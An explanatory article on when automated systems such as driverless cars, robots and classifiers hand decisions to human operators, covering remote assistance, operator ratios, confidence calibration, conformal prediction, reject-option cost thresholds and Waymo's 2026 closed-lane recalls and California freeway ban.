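# When AI systems hand decisions to human operators, and how many machines one operator can supervise

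## What it means for a machine to ask a person for help

Many automated systems, such as driverless taxis, hospital delivery robots and programs that sort X-rays, handle most cases themselves and pass the rest to a person, called an operator. This transfer is an escalation. A system escalates a case when it looks too unusual or when the system's confidence score, a number it computes to indicate how likely its decision is to be right, falls below a set threshold. Each escalation takes some of an operator's time, so a company that chooses a threshold is also choosing how many operators it will need. If it has already hired its operators, it is limited to thresholds that produce no more escalations than they can handle.

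### A blocked lane

Road construction is the usual example. Darcyne Foldenauer, director of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group that writes guidance for driverless fleets, described one case in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*. A driverless car finds construction equipment in its lane. Workers have sprayed temporary lines that lead onto the shoulder. The software detects both the equipment and the lines, but its rules normally forbid driving on the shoulder. So the car sends a request to a remote operator, along with the views from its cameras and other sensors. The operator sees that the new markings do lead traffic over the shoulder and answers that the car may proceed. The car then steers itself along the lines and around the equipment.

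SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering standard that most of the field takes its vocabulary from, describes two similar cases. In one, a car reports that it cannot get past unannounced roadworks, and the operator sends it a new path. In the other, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. The operator looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to go on.

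In all of these stories, the software first has to detect that something is out of the ordinary. ABC11's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) gives a passenger's account of a ride that went differently. Elliot Slade was travelling along Highway 101 near San Francisco in May 2026 when the car reached a construction zone. Slade said it first tried to merge into other lanes, and then "went through the cones and then sped up straight away". If a car's software mistakes a closed road for an open one, its confidence may never fall. The system then makes a wrong decision without asking for help, which is called an unflagged error, and an operator waiting for requests has no occasion to correct it.

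### Advice and control

The operator in Foldenauer's example gave permission but did not drive. The standard term for this is remote assistance, which SAE International defines as "information or advice" that a remote person gives a driverless vehicle so that it can continue a trip when it meets a situation it cannot manage. The vehicle still performs the whole driving task, which in the standard includes watching the road and planning manoeuvres as well as steering and braking. The operator may give the vehicle a revised goal, but choosing its destination or sending it out on a trip is dispatching, even if the same employee does both jobs.

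Remote driving means performing some or all of the driving task (braking, steering, accelerating, changing gear) from a distance in real time. A remote driver can overrule the vehicle's software on where the vehicle goes and how fast. The AVSC (2023) best practice makes the same distinction, describing remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations "without direct control of the vehicle".

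In letters to driverless-vehicle companies, Senator Markey's office (2026) observed that operating a vehicle and issuing specific directives to its software can be difficult to tell apart. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) propose a test based on where the operator's input enters the vehicle's software. They divide the software into stages for sensing the surroundings, planning a movement, and acting on the plan through the steering, throttle and brakes. An operator is assisting if their input enters at the sensing or planning stage, and driving if it goes straight to the controls. The operator's equipment doesn't matter under this test. An operator who turns a steering wheel to show that the car should go around an object is still assisting, as long as the car's software treats the gesture as information and works out the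 movement itself.

This settles who is driving but not who can cause a crash, which Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, considers the important question in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*. He lists what companies may ask an operator to decide: what a traffic signal shows, whether a shape on the road is a person, whether it is safe to move a car after a collision. He argues that calling these answers advice hides the fact that they are life-and-death driving decisions. In January 2024, for example, a Waymo robotaxi went through a red light after an operator gave it a wrong instruction, and a moped rider with a green light fell and slid, apparently in reaction to the car. Nobody reported an injury. The software was formally in charge of the driving throughout, but the car still followed the wrong instruction.

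The distinction matters for staffing mainly because the two kinds of help take up an operator's time differently. A remote driver has to watch the road continuously and can serve only one vehicle at a time, while an assistant can sometimes finish with a glance and a click. But Shi and colleagues argue that an operator must keep watching if their answer sends a car somewhere its software would not have gone, for example by telling it to ignore an object it has detected, because the car may no longer reliably avoid a collision. By that reasoning, an operator who answers in a few seconds could still be occupied until the car has cleared the roadworks.

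Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, point out that a remote driver can take over a moving vehicle before it reaches a difficult stretch, whereas in their analysis a remote assistant can help only once the vehicle has stopped. For that reason, they regard assistance as something of a last resort at roadworks. Hans works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving. The comparison concerns long-distance trucks, for which stopping on the highway is a serious matter. The disadvantage is presumably smaller for a taxi on a city street.

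The terminology is still changing. BSI (2023), the British standards body, counts advice to passengers and other road users as remote assistance but excludes any immediate safety-critical intervention. United Nations drafters used both "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" in their rules without agreeing on definitions. A proposal listed on GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would explain that the two terms were never meant to differ. SAE International issued a new edition of its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* in September 2026.

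### Somewhere to stop

A car that cannot continue needs to be able to wait safely until an operator responds. The state it waits in is called the minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not go on. The movement that gets the vehicle there is the minimal risk manoeuvre.

Several kinds of stop can count as a minimal risk condition. Connected Automated Driving's *minimal risk condition* gives the example of a highway vehicle with a minor sensor fault, which might pull onto the hard shoulder, slow gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow city shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might stop where it is. SAE International's definition allows both, and even a stop in a live traffic lane can qualify. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) criticised the term as ambiguous.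 The industry group AVSC (2025) has since published a separate taxonomy to distinguish the ways a driverless vehicle can end up stationary.

Vehicles can share operators only if they can stop without help. SAE International grades driving automation in levels. A Level 3 vehicle drives itself under defined conditions but relies on a person who is ready to take over. After alerting that person, it need only keep driving for "at least several seconds", so it cannot wait in a queue for an operator. A Level 4 vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition with no human help, so it can stop and wait its turn, although this delays its passengers and the traffic behind it.

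### Watching, and being on call

Companies arrange their operators in three main ways. The supervisor ratio, which is the number of machines in service per operator on duty, means something different in each.

In the oldest arrangement, one person watches one machine all the time, as a safety driver does in a test car. Inside Global Tech reports that California's 2026 rules require manufacturers to test with a driver in the vehicle before they test without one. Some companies use remote staff for the same job, whom Koopman describes as "continuously attentive safety drivers". Whether in the car or remote, the operator does not wait for a request for help. Part of the job is to catch mistakes the machine has not detected, so the arrangement offers some protection against them as long as the operator stays alert. It is expensive, and Koopman sees the wish to spread each salary over several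 vehicles as a motive for moving operators out of the car.

One person can instead watch several machines, usually on a set of screens. Hans and Walter call this remote monitoring when the observer cannot take over the driving. An observer who spots a problem can still provide assistance before the vehicle requests it. Here the supervisor ratio measures how thinly the company spreads a person's attention. An operator who goes from four vehicles to eight has half as long to look at each, and is more likely to be looking at another screen when trouble begins. The fan-out is the number of machines one operator can serve before performance drops.

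The third arrangement is a pool of people who act only when a machine asks for help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes remote operators who respond to specific requests but do not continuously monitor any vehicle or group of vehicles. The car's software can use or reject their advice. German law has a comparable role, the technical supervisor, who is responsible for a vehicle's compliance with traffic law without watching it constantly. To distinguish being reachable from monitoring, SAE International notes that a person can become aware of a fire alarm without having monitored it.

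In a pool, no machine is assigned to a particular operator, and the ratio of machines to operators is only an average. Waymo's roughly 70 people on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles do not each watch forty-odd cars. Whether a ratio of that size is comfortable depends on how often the cars request help and how long each request takes to answer. Suppose a pool has forty cars per operator and each request takes one minute. If each car requests help once in an eight-hour shift, the average operator is busy for forty minutes. If each car requests help once an hour, the average operator is busy for five hours and twenty minutes, and requests that arrive together will have to wait. Senator Markey's office complained in February 2026 that companies had published little about how often operators must step in, and without that figure an outsider can hardly judge a pool's ratio.

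Comparing ratios across arrangements is even riskier. Ten vehicles per operator could overload someone who has to watch all ten, but could leave a pool of operators who respond only to requests idle for most of the day. Those idle operators still wouldn't catch a car that goes wrong without requesting help, because they aren't watching the cars.

### Asking too often and asking too rarely

With a cautious threshold for asking for help, the car stops for nearly every bag, box and puddle and waits for somebody to look. The operator will almost always tell it to go ahead. Across a large fleet these requests add up, so cars wait longer for a free operator. Operators no longer get pauses between requests and grow tired, and a person who has just approved fifty bags may be slow to notice that the next object is something else.

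If a car needs little confidence to act without asking, it drives over what it takes to be a bag and is usually right. Passengers arrive sooner and the company needs fewer operators, but eventually the car will mistake something else for a bag. Requests for help leave a record, while an error the car doesn't flag may come to light only through a complaint or a crash. A company that lowers its confidence threshold therefore sees the savings immediately but learns of the harm later.

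Koopman told AutoVision News that frequent calls for assistance might be a concern for a fleet's economies of scale but not for its safety. He sees the danger in a car that fails to call and "is driving confused without realizing it". This reasoning holds as long as enough good operators are on duty. In his own essay, Koopman imagines the alternative, in which an underpaid operator, facing a timer that counts down to a reprimand, presses the button to proceed and moves on to the next request. The invented scenario shows how setting cars to call for help readily can create a safety problem when there are too few operators to answer.

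A machine that asks for help also has to wait for the answer before it acts. After a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, it sent a crash alert to its operations centre. According to Koopman, the software had misdiagnosed the crash, and the car began to pull over without waiting for a response. It dragged the person trapped underneath before the operators could intervene.

A company can reduce the trade-off by hiring more operators or by improving the software so that fewer cases are doubtful. How hard the remaining choice is depends on how much harm a delay does, which varies by use. A taxi stopped in traffic holds up other people within seconds. Delays matter less for slow shuttles and delivery vehicles on fixed routes. BSI's *Remote support for low speed automated driving systems*, a standard for these vehicles, covers monitoring, assistance and remote driving under very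 limited conditions. A hospital robot that meets a bed in a corridor can usually stand aside for a few minutes. A drone can hover only while its battery lasts. In medical screening, a scan that the software cannot classify can often wait until the afternoon for a radiologist, so a clinic can set a cautious threshold if it has enough radiologist time to read the scans it refers. A software agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer, can pause all night before it makes a payment or deletes a file, but the work may then not be ready by morning.

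## How a system judges that it is unsure

A confidence threshold is useful only if the confidence score falls when the system is about to make a mistake. Engineers can compute this score in several ways, but none is reliable in every situation.

### Where the confidence score comes from

Most image classifiers already produce a confidence score, so it is the signal of uncertainty that takes the least extra computation. A classifier gives each option on its list a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The confidence score is the highest of these probabilities. Suppose a car's software detects something on the road and gives raw scores of 4 to a bag, 1.5 to a rock and 0.5 to an animal. The exponentials are about 54.6, 4.5 and 1.6, so the probabilities are about 90, 7 and 3 percent, and the confidence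 score is 90 percent.

That percentage may not match how often the classifier is right. If further training doubles every raw score, the ranking stays the same but the confidence in the bag rises to 99 percent. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that the large image classifiers of the time were overconfident, while a small network of 1990s design was not. The probabilities also cover only the listed options. If the object is a mattress and the list has no mattress, the classifier must still divide 100 percent among the bag, the rock and the animal, and it may give nearly all of it to the bag.

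An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same job from different random starting points. If five networks give the bag 95, 90, 85, 40 and 30 percent, the average is 68 percent, and the spread is a sign of uncertainty that the first network's result alone would not have revealed. Five networks need about five times as much computing as one, which is a burden for a car that makes many decisions a second. They also usually learn from the same examples. If those examples include no lane closures at night, all five networks may misread one in the same way.

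A single language model can serve as a kind of ensemble, because its answers vary when a developer repeats the question. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version called self-consistency. The system generates, say, ten answers and returns the most common one. Its confidence level is one plus the number of times that answer appears, so an answer that appears seven times gets level eight out of eleven. Level one means the system could not extract any answer.

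Someone has to check a number of level-eight answers to find out how often they are correct, because level eight does not mean that an answer is 80 percent likely to be right. Saketos and colleagues point out that an answer can be wrong even when agreement is high, since a model that has learned the wrong dose of a drug may repeat it ten times. In their design, the rule for escalating uses the confidence level and the length of the queue but not the question itself, so it treats a query about a drug dose like any other query at the same level.

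Developers can also ask a language model to state its confidence as a percentage. This takes almost no extra computation, but the model produces the percentage in the same way as the rest of its text. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2024) found that the models it tested mostly gave figures between 80 and 100 percent, usually in multiples of five. A system that escalates decisions when the stated confidence is below 70 percent would therefore escalate almost none.

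Detectors of unfamiliar input examine the input rather than the system's answer. One design compares the network's internal representation of a new image with those of its training images, and raises an alarm if the distance is large. Another uses a second model to estimate how probable the image is. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) reports a failure of the second design, in which models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs. Even a detector that works will raise unnecessary alarms, for example when a self-driving car passes a new mural, and will miss mistakes the system makes in scenes that look familiar.

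### Calibration

All of these scores need a check against the truth. A score is calibrated if decisions scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten, decisions scored 0.6 are right six times in ten, and so on. The usual summary of how far a system falls short is its expected calibration error. To compute it, a developer sorts decisions into groups by score, finds the gap between average score and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

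expected calibration error = sum over groups of (decisions in group ÷ all decisions) × |accuracy − average score|

The table applies this to 1,000 invented decisions.

| Average score | Decisions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100 | 58 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 0.75 | 200 | 140 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 255 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.98 | 400 | 372 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
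| All | 1,000 | 825 | | | 0.047 |

An error of 0.047 can matter even though it looks small. Suppose the company escalates every case that scores below 0.95 and lets the system decide the other 400. Based on the scores, the company expects 2 percent of those decisions, or eight, to be wrong, but 28 are, three and a half times as many. A gap of five points matters far more near the top of the scale, where the company relies on errors being rare, than in the middle.

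A score can have a low calibration error and still be no use for deciding when to escalate. If 82.5% of a system's decisions are right and it gives every decision a score of 0.825, its calibration error is zero, but no threshold can separate the good decisions from the bad ones. Averages can also hide poor calibration in particular situations. If a car makes 1,000 decisions at a score of 0.98 and 980 are right, it is perfectly calibrated at that score, even if five of the ten decisions about roadworks were wrong.

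Developers can often correct a classifier's average overconfidence. Guo and colleagues divided all of a classifier's raw scores by a single constant, chosen on cases with known answers, which removed much of the overconfidence without changing which option the classifier ranked first. But later training can undo good calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an expected calibration error of 0.007 on a set of multiple-choice exam questions before the training that turned the model into an assistant, and 0.074 afterwards.

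More recent measurements are mixed. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan and colleagues asked leading language models very hard academic questions and had them give a percentage confidence with each answer. Calibration errors were above 70 percent, on a related measure that gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. That figure exaggerates the problem for everyday use, because the exam excluded questions that leading models could already answer, and the models tested date from early 2025. Still, a system escalates when it reaches the limit of its abilities, and these models stated high confidence at that limit even though their answers were mostly wrong.

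*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) studies models that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. It found no conflict between task success and good calibration. Rewording the instruction several ways and averaging the resulting confidence improved calibration. Confidence was often most reliable after the robot had made some progress on its task. This is a problem for a robot that has to decide before it moves whether to ask for help, but one that can pause halfway could wait for a more reliable estimate.

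### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a confidence score without assuming that it is calibrated. It produces a list of plausible answers that includes the right one at a rate the developer chooses in advance. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) uses this method to decide when an image classifier should pass a picture to a person.

1. The developer sets aside a calibration set, made up of cases with known answers that the model did not train on. Here it has 99 pictures.
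2. For each picture, the developer computes how poorly the model rated the right label. In the simplest version, this is one minus the probability that the model gave to that label, so a right label at 90 percent scores 0.1.
3. The developer chooses a tolerated miss rate, written α, of 10 percent. The cut-off is then a quantile of the 99 scores: sorted from lowest to highest, the one in position (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10), which is the 90th. Suppose it is 0.8.
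4. For a new picture, the system keeps every label that scores 0.8 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 20 percent. These labels form the prediction set.
5. If the set holds exactly one label, the system accepts it. If more than one remains, it asks a person.

With the earlier probabilities of 90, 7 and 3 percent, only the bag remains a possibility, and the car drives on. If the probabilities were 55 percent for a bag, 35 for an animal and 10 for a rock, both the bag and the animal would remain, and the car would hand the decision to the operator. The operator would also see that the object could be either a bag or an animal.

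Sometimes the set is empty, for instance when the model spreads its probability thinly over many labels. In the simple version above, an empty set suggests that the picture is very ambiguous, and Bary and colleagues send the picture to the person with the best overall record. Under two other scoring rules they tested, an empty set usually means the model is extremely confident, so they accept its answer.

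The prediction set is guaranteed to contain the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − α, here 90 percent. Leaving aside empty sets that the system accepts, an unflagged error can occur only when the set contains a single wrong label and therefore misses the right answer. Such errors can make up at most 10 percent of all cases on average.

Misses can make up more than 10 percent of the cases the system decides alone. Suppose the system accepts 600 of 1,000 pictures and escalates 400. The guarantee allows 100 misses, and all of them could fall among the 600, which would make one in six of the system's own decisions wrong. A company that wants to limit errors among accepted decisions needs a different calculation or a much smaller α. A smaller α produces longer lists and more requests, so choosing α amounts to choosing a threshold.

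The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With only 99 calibration cases, the prediction sets will typically include the right answer between 84 and 95 percent of the time, depending on which cases the developer collected. A larger calibration set narrows the range.

The method assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling new cases together with the calibration cases would not change the odds. A developer who calibrates a car on dry summer streets therefore has no guarantee for driving in snow. The method also gives no warning when the assumption fails. In snow, the prediction set may still contain a single label, in which case the car will keep driving.

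Bary and colleagues also use the prediction set to choose who should answer. They pass each picture to the person with the best record of telling apart the labels in the set, who may not be the best overall. The main alternative is learning to defer, which trains a system on its own errors and those of the people who assist it. On a collection of skin-lesion images, the learning-to-defer methods in their comparison needed 8,000 labelled examples from each person, while the conformal method needed 840 and was more accurate with two of the three classifiers. However, the nine "experts" in that test were simulated, with accuracies from 14 to 80 percent. Real dermatologists would presumably differ less, so there would be less to gain from choosing between them.

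### KnowNo and its successors

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) applies conformal prediction to robots. In its system, KnowNo, a language model plans the steps a robot takes to carry out a person's request. Suppose a person asks the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one metal and one plastic. The model writes several possible next steps, and the system labels each with a letter and adds an option for an action not on the list. The system then reads the probability the model gives each letter and uses conformal prediction to remove the unlikely options. If both bowls remain, the robot asks which to use.

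A language model can phrase one action in dozens of ways, and the probability of any one sentence depends on its length and wording as well as on whether the action makes sense. If a single letter stands for each action, the system can compare the actions directly.

If a robot had a 90 percent chance of getting each step right and the steps were independent, it would complete a five-step task only 59 percent of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks, scoring each one by the lowest confidence the model gave to any correct step, so that the guarantee covers the entire task. The guarantee assumes that the person answers correctly, that the robot can carry out each step, and that the language model receives an accurate written description of the scene. If the robot's vision software reports the metal bowl as plastic, the planner may not ask for help.

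Later systems try to reduce unnecessary questions. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) gives the language model a library of earlier cases with written explanations of why a plan was safe and matched the request. The model consults similar cases before it rates its options. Combined with conformal prediction, this kept the statistical guarantee and reduced needless requests for clarification. In *Explore until Confident* (2024), Ren and colleagues used a related method for a robot that answers questions about a building. The robot keeps exploring until conformal prediction indicates that it has seen enough to answer. This saves an operator's time when a better view would resolve the doubt, but a robot cannot find out by exploring which bowl a person had in mind.

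### Unflagged errors

A threshold cannot catch a confident mistake, because it sorts decisions by score and lets a wrong decision through along with the hundreds of right ones that score just as high. In the calibration table, a system that escalates everything below 0.95 sends 600 decisions to operators and gives them the chance to correct 147 errors, or about one error for every four requests. The other 28 errors are among the 400 decisions it keeps. To catch those, the company would have to escalate all 400, or about fourteen requests per error, and the system would no longer decide anything alone.

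Better calibration would lower the score of those 400 decisions from 0.98 to 0.93, so the company would know to expect 28 errors but not which decisions were wrong. Separating the wrong decisions from the right ones requires new information from a source such as another sensor, a better model or a person who watches without waiting for a request.

Unflagged errors are also hard to count. In the arrangement that Saketos and colleagues study, the system gets feedback on whether an answer was right only if it escalates the question. A few lucky results can make one confidence level look more reliable than it is. The system may then accept every later answer at that level and stop collecting the reviews that would expose the mistake. A company can avoid this by having people check a random sample of accepted decisions, but this takes up operators' time on decisions the system didn't escalate.

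A November 2026 recall shows how a hazard can disappear from the information a confidence score depends on. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed a police officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Software that judged only the current camera image could be highly confident at that point, because an intersection with no visible officer would look ordinary. It is not public whether Waymo's software worked that way. The company finished updating the software on November 6.

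### The California freeway ban

Waymo announced a second recall at the same time, over cars that had driven into closed freeway lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, Waymo described thirteen such entries. Six were in Phoenix in April, where cars "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs" into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help the cars recognize closures. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane.

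According to the filing, the May entries happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, "inappropriately" gave priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Software that does not recognise a closure has no basis for flagging its route as uncertain. A confidence score for identifying objects would not reveal the second fault, because the software could identify the cones with high confidence and still wrongly treat another hazard as more urgent.

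Waymo updated its software in the second half of June and began to return to freeways on June 25. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones more often, give them more weight, and slow the car if it detected that it might be in one. But Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo changed its software again on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

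California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from November 11. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department's reason, "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", and reports that the latest closure was on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The department also cited a car that seemed to try to get past highway patrol officers holding back traffic on another freeway. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets to "evaluate our performance", it told Paoletto (2026) for *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

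The public record does not show whether any of these cars requested help. The July filing describes what the thirteen cars did and why, but mentions no requests. Press statements from Waymo and the DMV about the November entries also leave the question open. The omission is weak evidence that no car requested help, since a recall filing has to explain a defect and its remedy, and a company could leave out a request that arrived too late to matter.

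The available evidence on causes suggests that the cars did not flag their errors, at least when they entered the closed lanes. The Phoenix cars did not recognise the closure signs. Wilkins, linking to the November recall filing, quotes official wording that describes the cars in the autumn incidents as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. A car that misses a sign may still notice the cones or workers further on and call an operator from inside the zone. The operator can then help the car get out, but is too late to keep it from going in. Waymo evidently had such situations in mind in June, when its changes included "more Remote Assistance capability" for cars that enter a freeway construction zone. To settle the matter, Waymo would have to publish when each car entered the closed lane and when it requested help, if it did.

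Rivers reports that the car in the highway patrol incident briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. In Foldenauer's example of a blocked lane, a car needed an operator's permission to use the shoulder. No public information shows whether anyone gave the car that police blocked permission or whether its software chose the shoulder alone, so the software may have made an error without flagging it, or a person may have given it a wrong answer.

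The entries also came in clusters: five in Phoenix on April 19, seven in the Bay Area on May 18, and three near Burlingame on November 9. The cars run much the same software, so if one misreads a closure, the next is likely to misread it too. An average error rate doesn't show this clustering. Even if the software handles the vast majority of closures correctly, car after car may enter the few it misreads until someone notices.

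### Triggers that need no confidence score

Because a confidence score can be high when the system is wrong, companies also use triggers that do not depend on one. The broadest is a limit on where and when a machine may work. For a driverless car, this limit covers the streets, speeds and weather in which the company allows it to drive, which engineers call its operational design domain. If a route leaves the permitted area, the software can reject it or refer it to a person. This check uses a map and a location, so the software does not have to interpret what the cameras show. The company can add planned closures to the map before the cars set out, but emergency or unreported closures will not be on it. Waymo's June changes included better identification of planned construction zones.

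Limits on operating conditions can also help when a system detects a danger but does not respond correctly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers Waymo cars that, on faster roads, "may slow but not stop" when they detect a flooded lane that might be impassable. A more sensitive detector would not help in such a case, because the software has already detected the danger. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which the cars could operate.

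A timer catches machines that have stopped making progress. A company might program a car to request help after it has stood still for thirty seconds with no red light or queue to explain the delay. The timer works whatever the cause, even when every confidence score is high, as when two robots in a corridor each wait for the other to pass. A short limit produces needless requests in heavy traffic, while a long one delays help when a car is blocking a street. A timer for stationary cars would not have caught a car driving at speed between cones.

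Collision sensors can alert an operator even if the software detected no problem beforehand, but after a collision the operator can only limit the harm. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian had sent a crash alert, but it moved again before anyone could respond. A collision trigger therefore has to keep the car still until a person has checked the scene, unless staying there would be more dangerous, as on a railway crossing.

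The freeway ban is a very blunt limit on the operating area. If it had been in force since the start of the year, it would have prevented the May and November entries in the Bay Area without any car having to recognise a cone, but not the six in Phoenix, because it applies only in California. It would also have prevented all the freeway trips in the state that went well. As of November 30, Waymo was still working on a remedy that would let the cars return to freeways.

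## Where to set the threshold

A company can set its threshold by comparing the expected cost of letting the system decide a case alone with the expected cost of having a person decide it. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out this comparison in 1957 for machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on cheques. Worn printing and electrical noise made some characters ambiguous, so Chow allowed the machine to reject a character instead of guessing. He assigned a cost to every possible misreading, a lower cost to a rejection, and the lowest to a correct reading. For each character, the machine calculates the expected cost of rejecting it and of each answer it could give, then chooses the option with the lowest expected cost.

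### The cost of one decision

Chow's rule treats a rejection as a fixed cost. If the rejected case goes to an operator, who may also get it wrong, the calculation needs four numbers:

- p is the probability that the system is right.
- q is the probability that the operator is right.
- E is the cost of a wrong decision.
- H is the cost of one review, including the operator's time and the delay while the machine waits.

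If the system decides alone, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)E. If the operator decides, the company pays H whatever the answer, and the operator is wrong with probability 1 − q, so the expected cost is H + (1 − q)E. Escalating is cheaper when

H + (1 − q)E < (1 − p)E

Dividing by E and rearranging gives

p < q − H/E

The threshold is therefore q − H/E. Review is worthwhile only if the operator is more reliable than the system by at least H/E.

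Suppose an error costs $100, a review costs $2 and the operator is right 97 percent of the time. The threshold is then 0.97 − 2/100 = 0.95. If the system is 90 percent likely to be right, deciding alone has an expected cost of $10, while a review costs $2 plus an expected $3 for the operator's mistakes, so the system should escalate. At 96 percent, deciding alone has an expected cost of $4 and escalating still comes to $5, so the system should decide alone.

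The table keeps the cost of a review at 2 and varies the other two numbers.

| Cost of an error (E) | Operator's accuracy (q) | H/E | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.002 | 0.968 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.97 |

Increasing the cost of an error from 100 to 1,000 raises the threshold by less than two points. The threshold cannot go above the operator's own accuracy, however costly an error is, because if the system is right 98 percent of the time and the operator 97 percent, handing over the decision makes an error more likely. A company that faces very costly errors will soon gain more from better operators or a second opinion than from a higher threshold.

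The threshold rises and falls by the same amount as the operators' accuracy. If their accuracy falls from 97 to 90 percent, the threshold drops from 0.95 to 0.88, and the system should ask them less often. A company that responds to a run of operator mistakes by escalating more cases to the same operators may make matters worse.

The rule depends only on which side of the threshold a case falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two labels in which declining to answer is a fifth as bad as answering wrongly. The system should then answer whenever its probability of being right is above 0.8, whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. An inaccurate score therefore does the most harm when it puts a case on the wrong side of the threshold.

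In the calibration table, the overconfident system keeps 400 decisions at a threshold of 0.95, and its 28 errors cost 2,800. Sending those decisions to operators who are right 97 percent of the time would cost 2,000, with 800 for the reviews and 1,200 for their 12 expected errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each type of answer.

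Separate thresholds also make sense if some mistakes are worse than others. Chow pointed out that misreading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than misreading it as a nine, presumably because an asterisk in the middle of a sum of money is easy to spot. For a driverless car, suppose that hitting an animal has a loss of 100, steering around a harmless bag has a loss of 1, and asking an operator, who for simplicity is always right, has a loss of 0.5. If b is the probability that the object is a bag, driving on has an expected loss of 100(1 − b) and going around it has an expected loss of b. The car should drive on only if b is above 0.995 and go around if b is below 0.5. Anywhere in between, it should ask, even if the object is 90 percent likely to be a bag.

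In practice, E and H are hard to estimate. A wrong decision by a car might delay a passenger by two minutes or kill somebody, and an average of the two describes neither outcome. H rises when other machines are waiting for the same operator, so some systems adjust the threshold to the length of the queue.

### Choosing a threshold from past cases

A company that cannot put a price on an error can still use its records to choose a threshold. It runs the system on cases with known answers, sorts them by confidence score, and counts the errors above each possible threshold. The table shows the results for an invented system that makes 10,000 decisions a day. The last two columns again assume that operators are 97 percent accurate, an error costs 100, and a review costs 2.

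| Threshold | Handled automatically | Reviews a day | Unflagged errors | Error rate of automatic decisions | Operators' errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 300 | 3.00% | 0 | 30,000 |
| 0.90 | 94% | 600 | 132 | 1.40% | 18 | 16,200 |
| 0.95 | 88% | 1,200 | 90 | 1.02% | 36 | 15,000 |
| 0.97 | 80% | 2,000 | 58 | 0.73% | 60 | 15,800 |
| 0.99 | 60% | 4,000 | 18 | 0.30% | 120 | 21,800 |

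A system's coverage is the share of cases it handles automatically. The error-coverage curve plots the error rate of these automatic decisions against coverage, and it normally rises as the system takes on more doubtful cases.

A company with a target error rate can read the threshold off the curve. If no more than 1 percent of automatic decisions may be wrong, 0.95 is slightly too low, while 0.97 meets the target but requires 2,000 reviews a day. A company with a fixed staff starts from the number of reviews. If its operators can handle 600 a day, the threshold is 0.90. Chow's 1957 paper offered this as an alternative to assigning costs to errors, with the aim of making the fewest errors for a given rejection rate. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) develops a similar approach that limits the share of rejected cases and needs neither exact probabilities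 nor costs.

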